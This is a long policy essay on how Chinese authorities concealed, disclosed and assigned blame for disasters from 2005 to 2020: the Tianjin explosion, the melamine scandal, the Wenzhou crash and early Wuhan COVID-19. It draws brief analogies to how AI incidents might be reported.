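Beijing regularly announces long lists of punished officials after accidents. In December 2005, the government said it had prosecuted 96 officials over mine accidents and demoted another 126, according to RFE/RL's *China Prosecutes 96 Officials For Coal-Mine Deaths* (2005), which added that two deputy provincial governors had been dismissed. According to a milder People's Daily account, quoted by China Digital Times, the State Council gave Gong Deshun, by then a former vice governor of Shaanxi, a demerit over an explosion that killed 166 miners.

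In 2013 the authorities again penalised officials as senior as vice governors. A fire at a poultry plant in Jilin killed 121 people that June. Claims Journal (2013) reported that a mayor and a Party chief lost their posts and that the authorities penalised 73 officials over two accidents in the province. They also planned to prosecute another 35 people.

These lists do not show how the party-state decides whom to punish. In *Yongshun Cai, State and Agents in China*, Doyon (2016) reviews a book on the subject for which Cai, a political scientist, examined hundreds of cases. According to Cai, superiors mainly consider how serious the consequences were and how responsible the official was. Doyon points out that Cai's cases suggest a more political process, in which media coverage, factional support and the effect on other officials' morale also matter. Investigators seldom pursue senior officials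 because they need permission from above to do so.

*Outside the Magistrate's Shadow* (Leo Yang Yang, 2026) links 1,528 fatal coal mine accidents between 2003 and 2012 to 11,190 news articles and to the careers of 967 city-level Party secretaries. Secretaries' careers suffered when media based outside their province covered an accident, but coverage by local media had no detectable negative effect. The damage was mostly lost advancement rather than formal removal, so lists of dismissed officials miss much of the punishment.

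Reporters from elsewhere probably travel to the worst accidents, which could account for part of the result. Yang tries to address this by looking at periods when other news crowded accidents out. So far, the test confirms that busy news periods affect outside coverage more than local coverage. This supports the idea that outside coverage itself ends careers, but doesn't prove it. If the idea is right, local leaders protect their careers better by keeping outside reporters away than by reporting promptly to superiors.

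From 2018 Beijing applied a harsher rule that automatically disqualified local officials from promotion after a major workplace accident, meaning one with at least three deaths. Stanford SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials* summarises a study of 276 cities from 2015 to 2022. Before the rule, officials worked harder after an accident to rescue their promotion prospects. New company registrations rose by almost 10 percent in the following weeks, and environmental penalties by about 3 percent. Once the rule was in force, neither measure rose after an accident, apparently because officials saw nothing left to gain.

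Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, and Stanford SCCEI credits the rule. Some of that improvement is probably real. But the rule gave officials an even stronger reason to report two deaths when there had been three, and Fisman and Wang's results are a reason to doubt that the whole decline is real. In Caixin Global's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026), an official of the Ministry of Emergency Management also says that local authorities frequently withhold the findings of accident investigations.

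### Jilin, melamine and Wenzhou

Three industrial disasters between 2005 and 2011 became national scandals because people outside the responsible officials' control noticed them.

On 13 November 2005 an explosion at a chemical plant in the city of Jilin killed five people and sent about 100 tons of benzene into the Songhua River. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the state oil company PetroChina. Everyone nearby knew about the explosion, so officials could hide only the pollution. The government of Harbin, a city of several million people downstream, learned of the benzene on 18 November but did not shut off the water supply until 22 November. It first told residents that the shutdown was for pipe maintenance, then admitted the real reason a day later, as the benzene approached the city and the Russian border beyond it.

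The environment minister, Xie Zhenhua, resigned. He returned to government in 2007 as a deputy head of the planning agency and later became China's chief climate negotiator. In January 2006 the State Council issued a national plan for environmental emergencies. Suttmeier notes that the environment agency received 45 reports of significant incidents in the two and a half months after the spill. Local officials reported more for a while, probably because they had just seen what could happen to people who kept quiet rather than because accidents had become so much more common.

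The melamine scandal took longer to become public. Milk dealers had been adding melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. Sanlu, a dairy company in the city of Shijiazhuang, had been receiving complaints about its infant formula since late 2007. On 2 August 2008, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened, Sanlu told the city government that the formula contained melamine. The city did not inform the province until 9 September. By then Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned part of Sanlu, had told its own government, which raised the matter directly with Beijing. A Shanghai newspaper named Sanlu on 11 September, and the company recalled its formula that day.

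The central government declared a highest-grade emergency within days and put the health ministry in charge of a leading group. About 300,000 infants fell ill and at least six died. Courts sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison and two other people to death. Shijiazhuang's Party secretary and mayor both lost their posts, and the head of the national quality inspection agency resigned. Beijing abolished an exemption that had spared trusted companies such as Sanlu from routine inspection, and the legislature passed a food safety law in 2009. The city government's five weeks of silence had broken rules that Beijing wrote after SARS to prevent such delays.

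On 23 July 2011 one high-speed train ran into another near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Passengers posted messages from the wreck within minutes, so nobody could have kept the collision secret for even an hour. Vice Premier Zhang Dejiang, who had been Guangdong's Party secretary during SARS, went to direct the rescue. The railway ministry removed three regional officials the next day.

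The ministry then lost control of how the crash was reported. Workers broke up and buried part of a damaged carriage at the scene. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive about 21 hours after the crash, after officials had said there were no more signs of life. Yang and colleagues mention that internet users doubted the official death toll. Propaganda officials ordered newspapers to rely on official reports, but several kept asking questions. Premier Wen Jiabao visited on 28 July and promised an open investigation. The State Council published its findings in December, months after the original deadline. It blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management, and listed 54 officials for punishment. The government slowed its trains, checked the network and, in 2013, abolished the railway ministry.

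The Wenzhou crash is the closest of these cases to a fatal accident with driverless taxis. It became public immediately, but the authorities controlled the evidence about its cause for five months. Outsiders would have even less to examine after an AI accident, because the company and its regulators would hold the software and the records of what it did.

### Bird flu in 2013

China responded very differently to H7N9, a strain of bird flu that had never infected people before. The first known patient fell ill in Shanghai on 19 February 2013. China CDC isolated the virus on 29 March, and two days later the health ministry announced three cases and notified WHO. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence at once, so foreign laboratories could develop tests. Shanghai closed its live poultry markets within a week. By the end of May about 130 people had caught the virus and more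 than 30 had died, but it did not spread easily from person to person.

The public learned of H7N9 less than six weeks after the first patient fell ill. With SARS, Guangdong took 12 weeks to publish anything, and honest national figures took five months. Officials were still not fully open about H7N9. Police detained people for spreading rumours about the virus. Posts about unexplained deaths at a Shanghai hospital appeared online in early March, while the national legislature was in session, and the announcement came two weeks after the session closed. But scientists had identified the virus only two days before the announcement, so uncertainty explains the wait at least as well as politics does.

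Better institutions deserve some of the credit. Hospitals had procedures for reporting unexplained pneumonia, and China CDC had laboratories that could identify a new virus. International rules adopted after SARS also required China to notify WHO promptly. China's leaders remembered how hiding SARS had hurt them. Xi Jinping, who had become president in March, had made no assurances about this disease that he would have to take back.

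The incentives also favoured disclosure more than usual. No official or company had caused the outbreak. Patients soon appeared in several provinces, so no single local leader could have contained the news or would have taken all the blame. Closing poultry markets ruined many farmers and traders but did not require a city to stop work. Shanghai could name the disease and offer a practical response when it announced the outbreak, whereas Guangdong's officials in 2003 had to admit they could do neither.

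One outbreak is not enough to separate the effect of the institutions from the effect of the incentives. Wuhan had the same reporting network six years later, but local officials prevented hospitals from using it, which suggests that the incentives mattered more. A serious AI incident would usually involve a company, often one that local leaders had supported, and those leaders would have reasons to keep quiet that Shanghai's leaders did not have in 2013.

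## The Tianjin port explosion and its aftermath, 2015 to 2019

On 12 August 2015, a chemical warehouse exploded in Tianjin, a large port city near Beijing. Local officials had much more to hide than Shanghai's had during the bird flu outbreak. The warehouse belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, a private company that had broken safety rules for two years with the help of people who were supposed to enforce them. The authorities could not conceal the explosion, so they tried to control what the public learned about its causes.

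### How Ruihai got its approvals

Most of what is known about Ruihai comes from the State Council's investigation report, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016). Yu Xuewei and Dong Shexuan controlled the company, which opened in November 2012. Yu had worked in the trade for years and knew that a proper licence required slow approvals from several departments. He gave cash, shopping cards, meals and rounds of golf to two officials at the city's port authority. One of them issued five temporary approvals in a form that the authority never used for any other company. Dong's father had been the port's police chief, and Dong used that connection to get past other officials.

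Ruihai began building its yard in March 2013 without permits, on land the city had set aside for ordinary warehouses. It started handling dangerous goods that May. For 11 months between January 2014 and June 2015, it lacked even temporary approval. It received a full licence on 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the explosion.

Several checks should have stopped the company:

- A builder owned by the state-run port group changed "dangerous goods warehouse" to "warehouse" on Ruihai's planning application but left the original label on the attached plan. The group's planning department noticed the mismatch and approved the application anyway.
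- A private safety assessor hid the fact that the site did not meet safety conditions, and staff at the centre reviewing the project replaced some of the experts.
- The Tianjin Academy of Environmental Science reported that 100 percent of the public supported the site, based on 128 questionnaires. Residents told reporters that nobody had consulted them, according to GIJN's *Chinese Media Investigate Deadly Explosion in Tianjin*, an article from a network of investigative journalists.
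- The port's fire brigade visited several times but never entered the customs area, where the fire later started.
- Work-safety inspectors knew that Ruihai stored chemicals but supervised it as an ordinary trading business.

The port's organisation made these failures more likely. The city had taken over the port from the transport ministry, but the ministry still mainly controlled the port's police and fire brigade. City departments had also handed some of their regulatory powers to the port group, which earned money from the companies it was supposed to regulate. The ministry's authority overlapped with the city's, so each office could assume that another was supervising Ruihai.

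By August 2015 the yard held 11,384 tonnes of 111 dangerous substances. They included 680.5 tonnes of sodium cyanide, a deadly poison, more than 42 times the amount the site was designed for. There were also 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which is used in fertiliser and explosives. National rules required ammonium nitrate to be moved directly between ships and trucks, so Ruihai should not have been storing any. The nearest homes were about 560 metres away (Zhengzhou Evening News, 2015), although the rules required at least 1,000.

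### The fire and the two explosions

The fire began in a container of nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material used in lacquers. Manufacturers keep it damp with alcohol or water because dry nitrocellulose slowly breaks down and gives off heat. Above 40°C it breaks down faster, and at about 180°C it can catch fire by itself. Ruihai's suppliers packed it in plastic bags tied with string instead of sealed, and workers had split some packages by handling them roughly. The temperature in Tianjin reached 36°C that day, and tests showed that the inside of a container could exceed 65°C in such weather. Some of the nitrocellulose dried out, and heat built up until it ignited at 10.51 pm.

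The first fire crew arrived five minutes later and asked Ruihai's staff what was burning. None of them knew. Containers blocked the way to the fire, so the firefighters sprayed the surrounding stacks to cool them. Ruihai did not warn neighbouring companies to leave.

The flames spread to the ammonium nitrate, which is stable at normal temperatures but can explode when hot enough. The first explosion came at 11.34 pm, with the force of about 15 tonnes of TNT. The second, 31 seconds later, was equivalent to about 430 tonnes. Firefighters later told Reuters that spraying water had made the fire worse (*Chinese Government Releases Report on Tianjin Blast*, 2016), but the investigators rejected this.

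The explosions killed 165 people and left eight missing. Another 798 needed hospital treatment. Of the confirmed dead, 99 were firefighters and 11 were police officers. The investigators counted 304 damaged buildings, 12,428 damaged cars and direct losses of 6.87 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Insurers estimated much higher losses.

Within hours of the explosion, before dawn, Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led a State Council team to Tianjin. Xi Jinping later chaired a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on the disaster. Tianjin's mayor and acting Party secretary, Huang Xingguo, commanded the rescue, which involved more than 16,000 people. The central leadership moved much faster than it had against SARS, mainly because residents were filming the explosion and it did not have to rely on local officials to report it.

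### Controlling the story of a visible disaster

According to China Media Project (2015), a research group that studies Chinese media, a resident posted pictures of the fire on the messaging service WeChat five minutes before the first explosion. At 11.49 pm, Tencent, which owns WeChat, published a headline about a mushroom cloud. The Tianjin police did not issue a statement until 2.44 am.

Officials soon issued orders to the media. ChinaFile's *4 Questions Chinese Want Answered After Deadly Tianjin Blast* (2015) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, told websites to follow state media. Tianjin's authorities barred editors and reporters from sharing news of the explosion on social media. On 17 August propaganda officials told news organisations to withdraw their journalists from the city and use only official information.

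The CAC also acted against people who posted about the disaster. *Tianjin disaster takes social news sharing to new levels in China* (Dwyer and Xu, 2015) reports that regulators investigated more than 360 social media accounts, closed 160 permanently and suspended another 200. They also investigated 50 websites for spreading rumours and shut down 18. The Zhengzhou Evening News had to close its WeChat account for a week after it reported that Tianjin's leadership would change.

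Some of the rumours were false and frightening, including stories of a terrorist attack. Others were closer to the truth. The rumours Dwyer and Xu list include a claim that sodium cyanide was leaking into the city's sewage. State Council investigators later found that most of the contaminated runoff had entered underground pipes around the site and that cyanide was the main pollutant.

Officials held press conferences but avoided the most important questions. On the afternoon of 13 August a reporter asked how far dangerous goods should be from homes. Wen Wurui, an environmental official, mentioned "a standard limit" and then stopped talking, while the five men on the platform looked at one another. China Central Television, which was broadcasting live, cut back to the studio.

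At another briefing, Gao Huaiyou, deputy head of the city's work-safety bureau, said he could not give an accurate list of the chemicals because the stock changed constantly, the explosion had wrecked Ruihai's offices, and its managers disagreed about what had been there. This was partly true. One Ruihai executive told the Zhengzhou Evening News (2015) that there had been about ten containers of ammonium nitrate holding 20 tonnes each, a quarter of the amount investigators eventually established. But the investigators compiled their inventory largely from customs, port and maritime databases, so government offices already held much of the information and could have published a provisional list within days.

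Reporters investigated the explosion themselves. They found environmental assessments on government websites, looked up Ruihai's directors in the company register and measured distances on satellite maps. Between 13 and 19 August 2015, *The Beijing News* printed 43 pages about the disaster. Censors could delete articles, but they could not easily withdraw documents that officials had already published and journalists had copied.

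The table separates what the authorities or the company concealed from what was open. It draws on China Media Project and the State Council investigation.

| Question | Concealed at first? | How the answer came out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | No | Residents posted videos within three minutes of the explosion |
| Who died | Partly: official notices left out missing firefighters whom the port had hired on contract | Caixin reported on the contract crews on 14 August, and relatives protested at a press conference the next day |
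| What was in the yard | Yes, although some of the uncertainty was real | *Southern Metropolis Daily* estimated 700 tonnes of sodium cyanide on 15 August; the full inventory followed in February 2016 |
| Who owned Ruihai | Yes, by the owners, who used other people's names | *Caijing* magazine identified the former police chief's son on 16 August |
| Who approved the site | Yes | Reporters found some of the approvals in August; investigators named the officials six months later |

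After the explosion, staff at the design institute that had planned the yard also tampered with evidence by altering their original drawings, which had wrongly allowed ammonium nitrate and sodium cyanide to be stored in the open. Investigators, who had the power to seize documents and arrest people, discovered the changes, but journalists could not have checked the drawings.

Censors seem to have been stricter about the firefighters' deaths and the site's approvals than about Ruihai's owners. Several articles on the first two subjects disappeared within days, while many about the owners were still online on 20 August. The sample is small, but the difference would make sense. Stories about corrupt businessmen helped the leadership show that it was hunting for culprits, whereas stories about the rescue and the approvals made the government itself look bad.

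Qian Gang, the director of the China Media Project, gives two other reasons why reporters had so much freedom. Tianjin is close to Beijing, where many news organisations are based, so large numbers of journalists arrived before the local government could stop them. Premier Li Keqiang had also publicly called for open and transparent information. He had not done so after a cruise ship sank in the Yangtze that June, killing more than 400 people, when media controls were much tighter.

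### The detentions, the report and the trials

By 27 August police had detained 12 people from Ruihai, and authorities had accused 11 officials of dereliction of duty or abuse of power, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China detains more suspects over deadly chemical disaster in Tianjin*. In September prosecutors ordered the arrest of Gao Huaiyou, the official who had said he could not list the chemicals.

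The most senior official to fall was Yang Dongliang, head of the State Administration of Work Safety, the national regulator. On 18 August the Party's discipline inspectors announced that they were investigating him for "serious violations of law and discipline". China Media Project reported that he had become leader of the State Council's investigation of the explosion three days earlier. But the State Council says it created its investigation team on 18 August, led by Yang Huanning of the public security ministry. Yang Dongliang may have led an earlier inquiry.

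It is uncertain whether his fall was punishment for the disaster, though it looked that way. He had been a vice mayor of Tianjin until 2012, and in 2017 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for corruption. The investigation report does not list him among the people responsible for the explosion. Discipline inspectors may already have been preparing a case against him, and the explosion may have affected only its timing.

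In September Li told the investigators to publish their conclusions and the punishments (Zhengzhou Daily, 2015). They did so on 5 February 2016. By then police and prosecutors had opened criminal cases against 49 people, 24 from companies and 25 from government bodies and the port group. The investigators named another 123 people as responsible. One of them had died, and the investigators recommended formal discipline for 74 and a warning talk or criticism for 48.

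Courts in Tianjin tried the 49 criminal defendants between 7 and 9 November 2016 and sent all of them to prison. FreightWaves' *China sentences 49 to prison in Tianjin explosion cases* lists the sentences. Yu Xuewei, who had paid bribes worth 157,500 yuan (about $23,000), received a suspended death sentence, which courts usually reduce to life in prison. The other 12 defendants from Ruihai received between three years and life, and 11 people from safety-assessment firms also went to prison. The 25 officials, including the head of the city's transport commission, received between three and seven years.

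### How far up the blame went

The investigators recommended discipline for five officials of vice-ministerial rank: two vice mayors of Tianjin, the Party secretary of the district that contained the port, a vice minister of transport and a deputy head of the customs service. Their penalties ranged from a demerit to a lower civil-service grade, but all five were to keep their posts. The investigators recommended dismissing 21 people, all of lower rank. The city government and the transport ministry only had to submit self-criticisms.

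One reason may be that the investigation team included the transport ministry, the work-safety regulator and the Tianjin government, all of which had supervised parts of the port. Li had promised to punish those responsible "no matter who" they were, but the team was in a poor position to investigate its own superiors.

Ruihai built its yard and obtained most of its approvals while Sun Chunlan was Tianjin's Party secretary, from late 2012 to the end of 2014. She was a member of the Politburo by the time of the explosion, and the investigators did not name her. Huang Xingguo, who succeeded her as acting secretary, kept his job for another year after the explosion. Discipline inspectors began investigating him in September 2016, and a court later sentenced him to 12 years for bribery, but no public finding connects his case to the explosion.

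The Party protected Politburo members when it assigned blame for Tianjin, as it had after SARS. It punished lower officials much more harshly than in 2003, and 25 of them went to prison.

### Did the punishments make industry safer?

A chemical plant exploded in Dongying, Shandong province, on 31 August 2015, less than three weeks after the Tianjin explosion, killing 13 people. *Major Explosion at a Chemical Company in China* reports that an explosion at a chemical company in Yibin, Sichuan province, killed 19 in July 2018. China has thousands of chemical plants, so a few explosions don't show that safety failed to improve overall. Official accident counts can't settle whether it improved either, because officials had reasons to understate them.

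Beijing changed more than the penalties. The State Council General Office's *危险化学品安全综合治理方案* (November 2016) began a three-year overhaul of chemical safety meant to apply the lessons of Tianjin. In March 2018 the national legislature approved a Ministry of Emergency Management, which combined the work-safety regulator with the State Council's emergency office, the fire services (previously part of the police) and the disaster-relief duties of several other ministries. Health emergencies stayed with the National Health Commission.

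The Tianjin investigators had proposed giving one department overall responsibility for chemical safety, and the new ministry came close to that. It could also send firefighters and chemical experts to a disaster without first negotiating with another ministry. But emergency bureaus in cities and counties still answered to local leaders, who decided their staffing and budgets. The merger reduced divisions between ministries much more than it reduced the central government's dependence on local governments.

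The ministry faced its first major test on 21 March 2019, when a Jiangsu Tianjiayi Chemical plant exploded in Xiangshui county, in the eastern province of Jiangsu. Zheng (2019) reported in *Death toll from China chemical plant blast rises to 78* that it was the country's deadliest industrial accident since Tianjin. According to the official findings in Xinhua's *Cause of deadly chemical plant blast in East China revealed* (2019), the explosion killed 78 people, severely injured 76 and caused direct losses of 1.99 billion yuan. It happened after nitrified chemical waste, which the company had stored illegally for years, ignited by itself.

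The authorities had known for more than a year that the plant was dangerous. In February 2018 the national work-safety regulator had cited it for 13 violations, including leaking tanks and inadequate training, according to China Labour Bulletin's *At least 78 dead, hundreds injured in massive chemical plant explosion* (2019). That year officials suspended every chemical company in the industrial park to make them correct safety problems. Inspectors then found too much hazardous waste at Tianjiayi and told the company to dispose of it by 31 December 2018. The company did not comply, according to Caixin's *Xiangshui Chemical Factory's Recipe for Disaster* (2019), and the plant exploded 11 weeks after the deadline.

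Inspectors had often failed to carry out checks at Tianjin. At Xiangshui they found the waste and set a deadline, but nobody closed the plant when the deadline passed. Better reporting to Beijing would have helped little, because a national regulator had already recorded many of the plant's faults.

The Tianjin prison sentences probably did little to deter the officials responsible for Xiangshui. The punishment depended on an explosion, and the chance that any particular plant would explode in a given year was small, so an official could reasonably expect to get away with leaving it open. Closing a plant immediately reduced jobs and tax revenue in the county. A smaller penalty for every missed deadline might have been a better deterrent than long prison terms after a disaster.

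The ministry does not deserve all the blame for Xiangshui. It was a year old, the waste had started accumulating before the ministry existed, and environmental agencies shared responsibility for hazardous waste. But Xiangshui shows that merging departments in Beijing had not yet given local inspectors enough power to stop a dangerous business.

Disclosure had not improved either, and the fast, critical reporting that had been possible at Tianjin had not become normal practice. According to GIJN, many journalists travelled to Xiangshui, but censors banned many of their first reports, and Caixin's detailed investigation appeared only two months later, when the controls had loosened.

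The punishments resembled those for earlier accidents. CGTN's *61 public servants held accountable in eastern China chemical blast case* (2019) reported that the province's executive vice governor and another vice governor were among those held responsible. In 2020 courts sentenced 53 people, including 15 public servants, according to Sixth Tone, a news site in Shanghai. One was the former head of the county's emergency management bureau. Caixin's *China Punishes Scores of Officials for Negligence in Two Fatal Accidents* (2023) reported that vice governors were blamed again that year, after a factory fire in Henan and a mine collapse in northern China together killed nearly 100 people. Vice governors had faced penalties for industrial accidents since at least 2005, so the highest rank usually punished had hardly changed.

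Beijing ordered nationwide inspections of chemical plants in April 2019 and again that November. Legal reform took longer. The Tianjin investigators complained in 2016 that China had no single law on hazardous chemicals. The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed one almost ten years later, *中华人民共和国危险化学品安全法* (2025). It covers the production, storage, use, sale and transport of hazardous chemicals, but leaves the disposal of discarded ones to separate environmental rules.

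## Wuhan before the lockdown, December 2019 to 23 January 2020

In July 2019 the National Health Commission ran a national exercise simulating the arrival of a new coronavirus from abroad, in which officials practised reporting, testing, moving patients and informing the public. Hubei province held its own drills for an imported respiratory disease before its capital, Wuhan, hosted the World Military Games that autumn. Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, had said in the spring that he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen again. Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, uses these preparations to reject the idea that China was simply unready.

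A new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan within months of the exercises. The city had leading hospitals and laboratories that had studied such viruses for years, but three weeks passed between its first public notice of the outbreak, on 31 December, and the official admission on 20 January that the disease spread from person to person. The exercises may have been too easy, because local leaders have little reason to hide a disease that arrives from abroad when nobody blames their city for it.

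### The first reports and the leak

Chinese authorities say the first known patient fell ill on 8 December, although doctors at a Wuhan hospital dated the first case to 1 December. For most of that month nobody knew that the scattered pneumonia patients had the same disease, which explains the early silence. The Congressional Research Service's chronology for the US Congress, *COVID-19 and China* (2020), shows that this changed quickly after Christmas.

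On 24 December, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to Vision Medicals, a private genomics company. On 27 December, the company phoned to say it had found a new coronavirus. The same day, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reported three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia. She reasoned that they were unlikely to have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious. Her hospital told the district's disease control centre. By 29 December, a second company, BGI Genomics, had sequenced the virus, but it did not know that several people were ill and missed the significance of the result.

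Hospitals reported their suspicions by telephone instead of using the direct reporting system. On the afternoon of 30 December, the Wuhan health commission ordered them to count their cases and email it the totals by 4 pm. It sent a second notice that evening. Someone leaked each notice online within about ten minutes.

Gao Fu learned of the outbreak from these leaks. Swaine cites an account in which Gao asked the head of Wuhan's disease control centre why nobody had used the network for so many days. The World Health Organization found out from a machine translation of a Chinese news story about the notices. Wuhan formally alerted Beijing on 31 December, and early that afternoon it told the public about 27 cases. The National Health Commission sent its first team the same day.

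That was much faster than Guangdong's disclosure of SARS. But the formal alert and the public statement both came after the leak, so the speed is weak evidence of how soon Wuhan's authorities would have disclosed the outbreak without it.

### Li Wenliang and the rumour cases

Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on 30 December that identified one patient's illness as SARS. The virus was actually a close relative of SARS that nobody had named yet. Ai reported the result to the hospital's public health department. She also circled the word "SARS" in red and sent a photograph of the report to colleagues so that they would protect themselves. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital who did not know her, received the image and forwarded it that evening to a private chat group of former classmates. He told them there were seven confirmed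 SARS cases from the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market.

On 1 January the Wuhan police announced they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumours", and national media repeated the warning. It is unclear whether Ai or Li was among the eight. The next morning a hospital official rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the cases with anyone, even her husband. On 3 January police made Li sign a letter stating that his message was false and had "severely disturbed social order". He entered hospital with the new disease on 12 January and died on 7 February, aged 33. His death caused a national uproar, and the authorities later exonerated him.

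The police could argue that Li had called the disease SARS when it was not, and Chinese law prohibits false reports about epidemics. The hospital has no such defence for its treatment of Ai, who had shared a genuine laboratory report with other doctors. It wanted to stop a warning, which was concealment, and its actions also discouraged later warnings. Dali Yang told the Associated Press that the punishments amounted to "intimidation of an entire profession" (*China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*, 2020).

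Unlike Jiang Yanyong, the SARS whistleblower, Li was only trying to warn a few friends. A party-state that punishes private warnings between colleagues will not only keep news from the public but also hear less from its own experts.

### Early censorship online

Censorship of social media began at almost the same time. *Censored Contagion* (Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata, 2020), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes tests of two Chinese platforms. One of them, the live-streaming service YY, stores its list of banned words in its app, so the researchers could download the complete list every hour. On 31 December YY added 45 terms about the outbreak, including "Unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "Wuhan seafood market" and a name for the city's health commission, which had published its first statement on the outbreak that day.

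The messaging service WeChat filters messages on its own servers, so outsiders cannot download the list of banned words. Researchers sent news articles between test accounts and recorded which never reached an account with a Chinese phone number. They then shortened each blocked article to find the words responsible. Between 1 January and 15 February they found 516 banned combinations of words, 132 in January and 384 in the first half of February. Of these, 192 referred to China's top leaders, mostly Xi. Another 51 were neutral references to government policies that Chinese officials or media in China had already made public.

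The tests could find only combinations that appeared in the chosen articles, so WeChat probably blocked many more. Some of the February increase may reflect the growing number of articles about the virus. The tests also do not show who ordered the censorship. Ruan and colleagues infer that the government pressured companies, which is likely, but companies can also ban words in advance to avoid trouble.

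### Samples and sequences

Authorities in both Beijing and Wuhan restricted scientific information. On 1 January Hubei's health commission reportedly told genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy any they already had. Two days later the National Health Commission reportedly ordered laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them, and not to publish anything about the disease.

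Swaine suggests that officials wanted only properly equipped laboratories to handle a dangerous virus. That is a good reason to move samples, so this part of the order looks like ordinary procedure. The safety concern does not explain the ban on publishing, since a genetic sequence cannot infect anyone.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced the virus on 2 January. China CDC experts later wrote that their agency had sequenced it on 3 January, although the official timeline gives 7 January. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen at Fudan University in Shanghai finished sequencing it on 5 January and informed the authorities. State media announced the new coronavirus on 9 January, a day after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

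Foreign laboratories still needed the sequence to develop tests. On 11 January an Australian colleague of Zhang's posted it online, and China CDC and two other Chinese teams released their own sequences later that day. On 12 January Shanghai's health commission closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". It gave no reason, and the *South China Morning Post* could not establish whether the publication was the cause. The sequence became public nine days after the Wuhan institute had it, and Zhang's team seems to have brought the release forward by acting before the government did.

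### How the official count stood still

The Wuhan health authorities decided early on to count a patient as a case only if he or she had some connection with the Huanan market. There was reason to suspect the market, because animals had passed SARS to people in 2003 and most of the first patients in Wuhan worked at the market or had been near it. In an interview with Peaple (2024), the political scientist Dali Yang adds that some leading experts feared a broader definition would leave them with too many people to test during the flu season.

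The family Zhang Jixian treated had no connection with the market. Officials closed the market on 1 January, and if animals there had been the only source, new cases should soon have stopped. Hospitals kept admitting people with the same symptoms, but these patients had not been near the market, so they did not meet the case definition. The definition therefore excluded the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. Rules for reporting AI incidents could have the same defect if they covered only the kinds of failure their drafters expected.

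Accounts differ on who was responsible for the case definition. Lv and colleagues say the Wuhan commission changed the protocol of Beijing's experts to require that cases had been exposed to the market. Yang's account gives the experts a larger part in the mistake. The definition probably began as an honest error, and requiring hospital, district, city and provincial experts to examine each case was slow. But according to Chinese reports that Swaine cites, officials were to pass on the criteria only in person, by telephone or in voice messages, most likely to avoid a written record.

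The timing of the city's updates is also suspicious. Wuhan's legislature met from 6 to 10 January, and the health commission published no updates during those five days. Hubei's provincial legislature then met in the city from 12 to 17 January. The commission published daily updates during that meeting but reported no new infections until the meeting closed.

*For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021) describes a meeting on 10 January between Beijing's second expert team and local officials. A Wuhan doctor who attended recalled that the city had 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones. The experts wanted to announce both figures, but the city published only the confirmed cases. This account rests on one witness, identified by a pseudonym, though it fits the public record.

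| Date in January 2020 | Wuhan's official total | What some officials or scientists knew |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 59 cases of unexplained pneumonia | At least three laboratories had sequenced a new coronavirus (Congressional Research Service) |
| 11 January | 41 confirmed cases | More than 100 suspected cases were awaiting tests (Liu) |
| 15 January | 41 | China CDC had begun its highest-level emergency response internally (Associated Press) |
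| 17 January | 45 | |
| 19 January | 62 | China CDC recorded infections that a Hong Kong scientist had found in Shenzhen a week earlier (Associated Press) |
| 20 January | 198 | Beijing's senior experts had confirmed that the virus spread between people |

The figure of 59 counted people with symptoms, while the later figure of 41 counted infections confirmed by tests that had only just become available, so the fall is less damning than it looks. The number of confirmed cases then stayed at 41 throughout the provincial meeting, which is harder to excuse because doctors were still seeing new patients.

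Hospital staff were also falling ill. A patient who had surgery at Wuhan Union Hospital on 7 January infected 14 of them, yet official statements denied any infections among medical workers. The second expert team was in Wuhan from 8 to 16 January. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses had caught the virus by then, but the team found no clear sign of spread between people. The team erred by looking mainly for severe pneumonia and for visitors to the market, but one expert told *Caijing* magazine that local officials had also refused to cooperate fully. When experts asked the leaders of the local health commission to report truthfully, the leaders asked in return whether they were suspected of concealment.

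### What Beijing knew and withheld

Bad information from Wuhan is a plausible excuse for the central government's conduct in the first two weeks of January. Internal bulletins obtained by the Associated Press show that China CDC registered no new cases from 5 January until almost the end of the provincial meeting. It is uncertain whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them.

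The Shenzhen infections suggest that the obstacles to reporting cases extended beyond Wuhan. By 12 January the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung had confirmed the virus in six members of one Shenzhen family. Yuen says he informed disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, but the cases did not enter the national figures for another week.

Xi's own knowledge is harder to establish. On 7 January he chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, and news reports of the meeting at the time did not mention the outbreak. In February, when the public was angry about the delay, the Party published a speech in which Xi said he had "raised a demand" at that meeting for controlling the disease. The claim made him look attentive, and no record of the demand is public. If the claim is true, he knew of the outbreak 13 days before he spoke about it publicly.

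The evidence for the following week is better. On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan. The next day the health minister, Ma Xiaowei, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. The Associated Press obtained a memo of the meeting from an anonymous source and confirmed its contents with two other people. Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. According to the memo, the virus might spread between people, the coming holiday made the risk high, and every locality had to prepare for a pandemic. Ma was passing on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, but the memo does not specify them.

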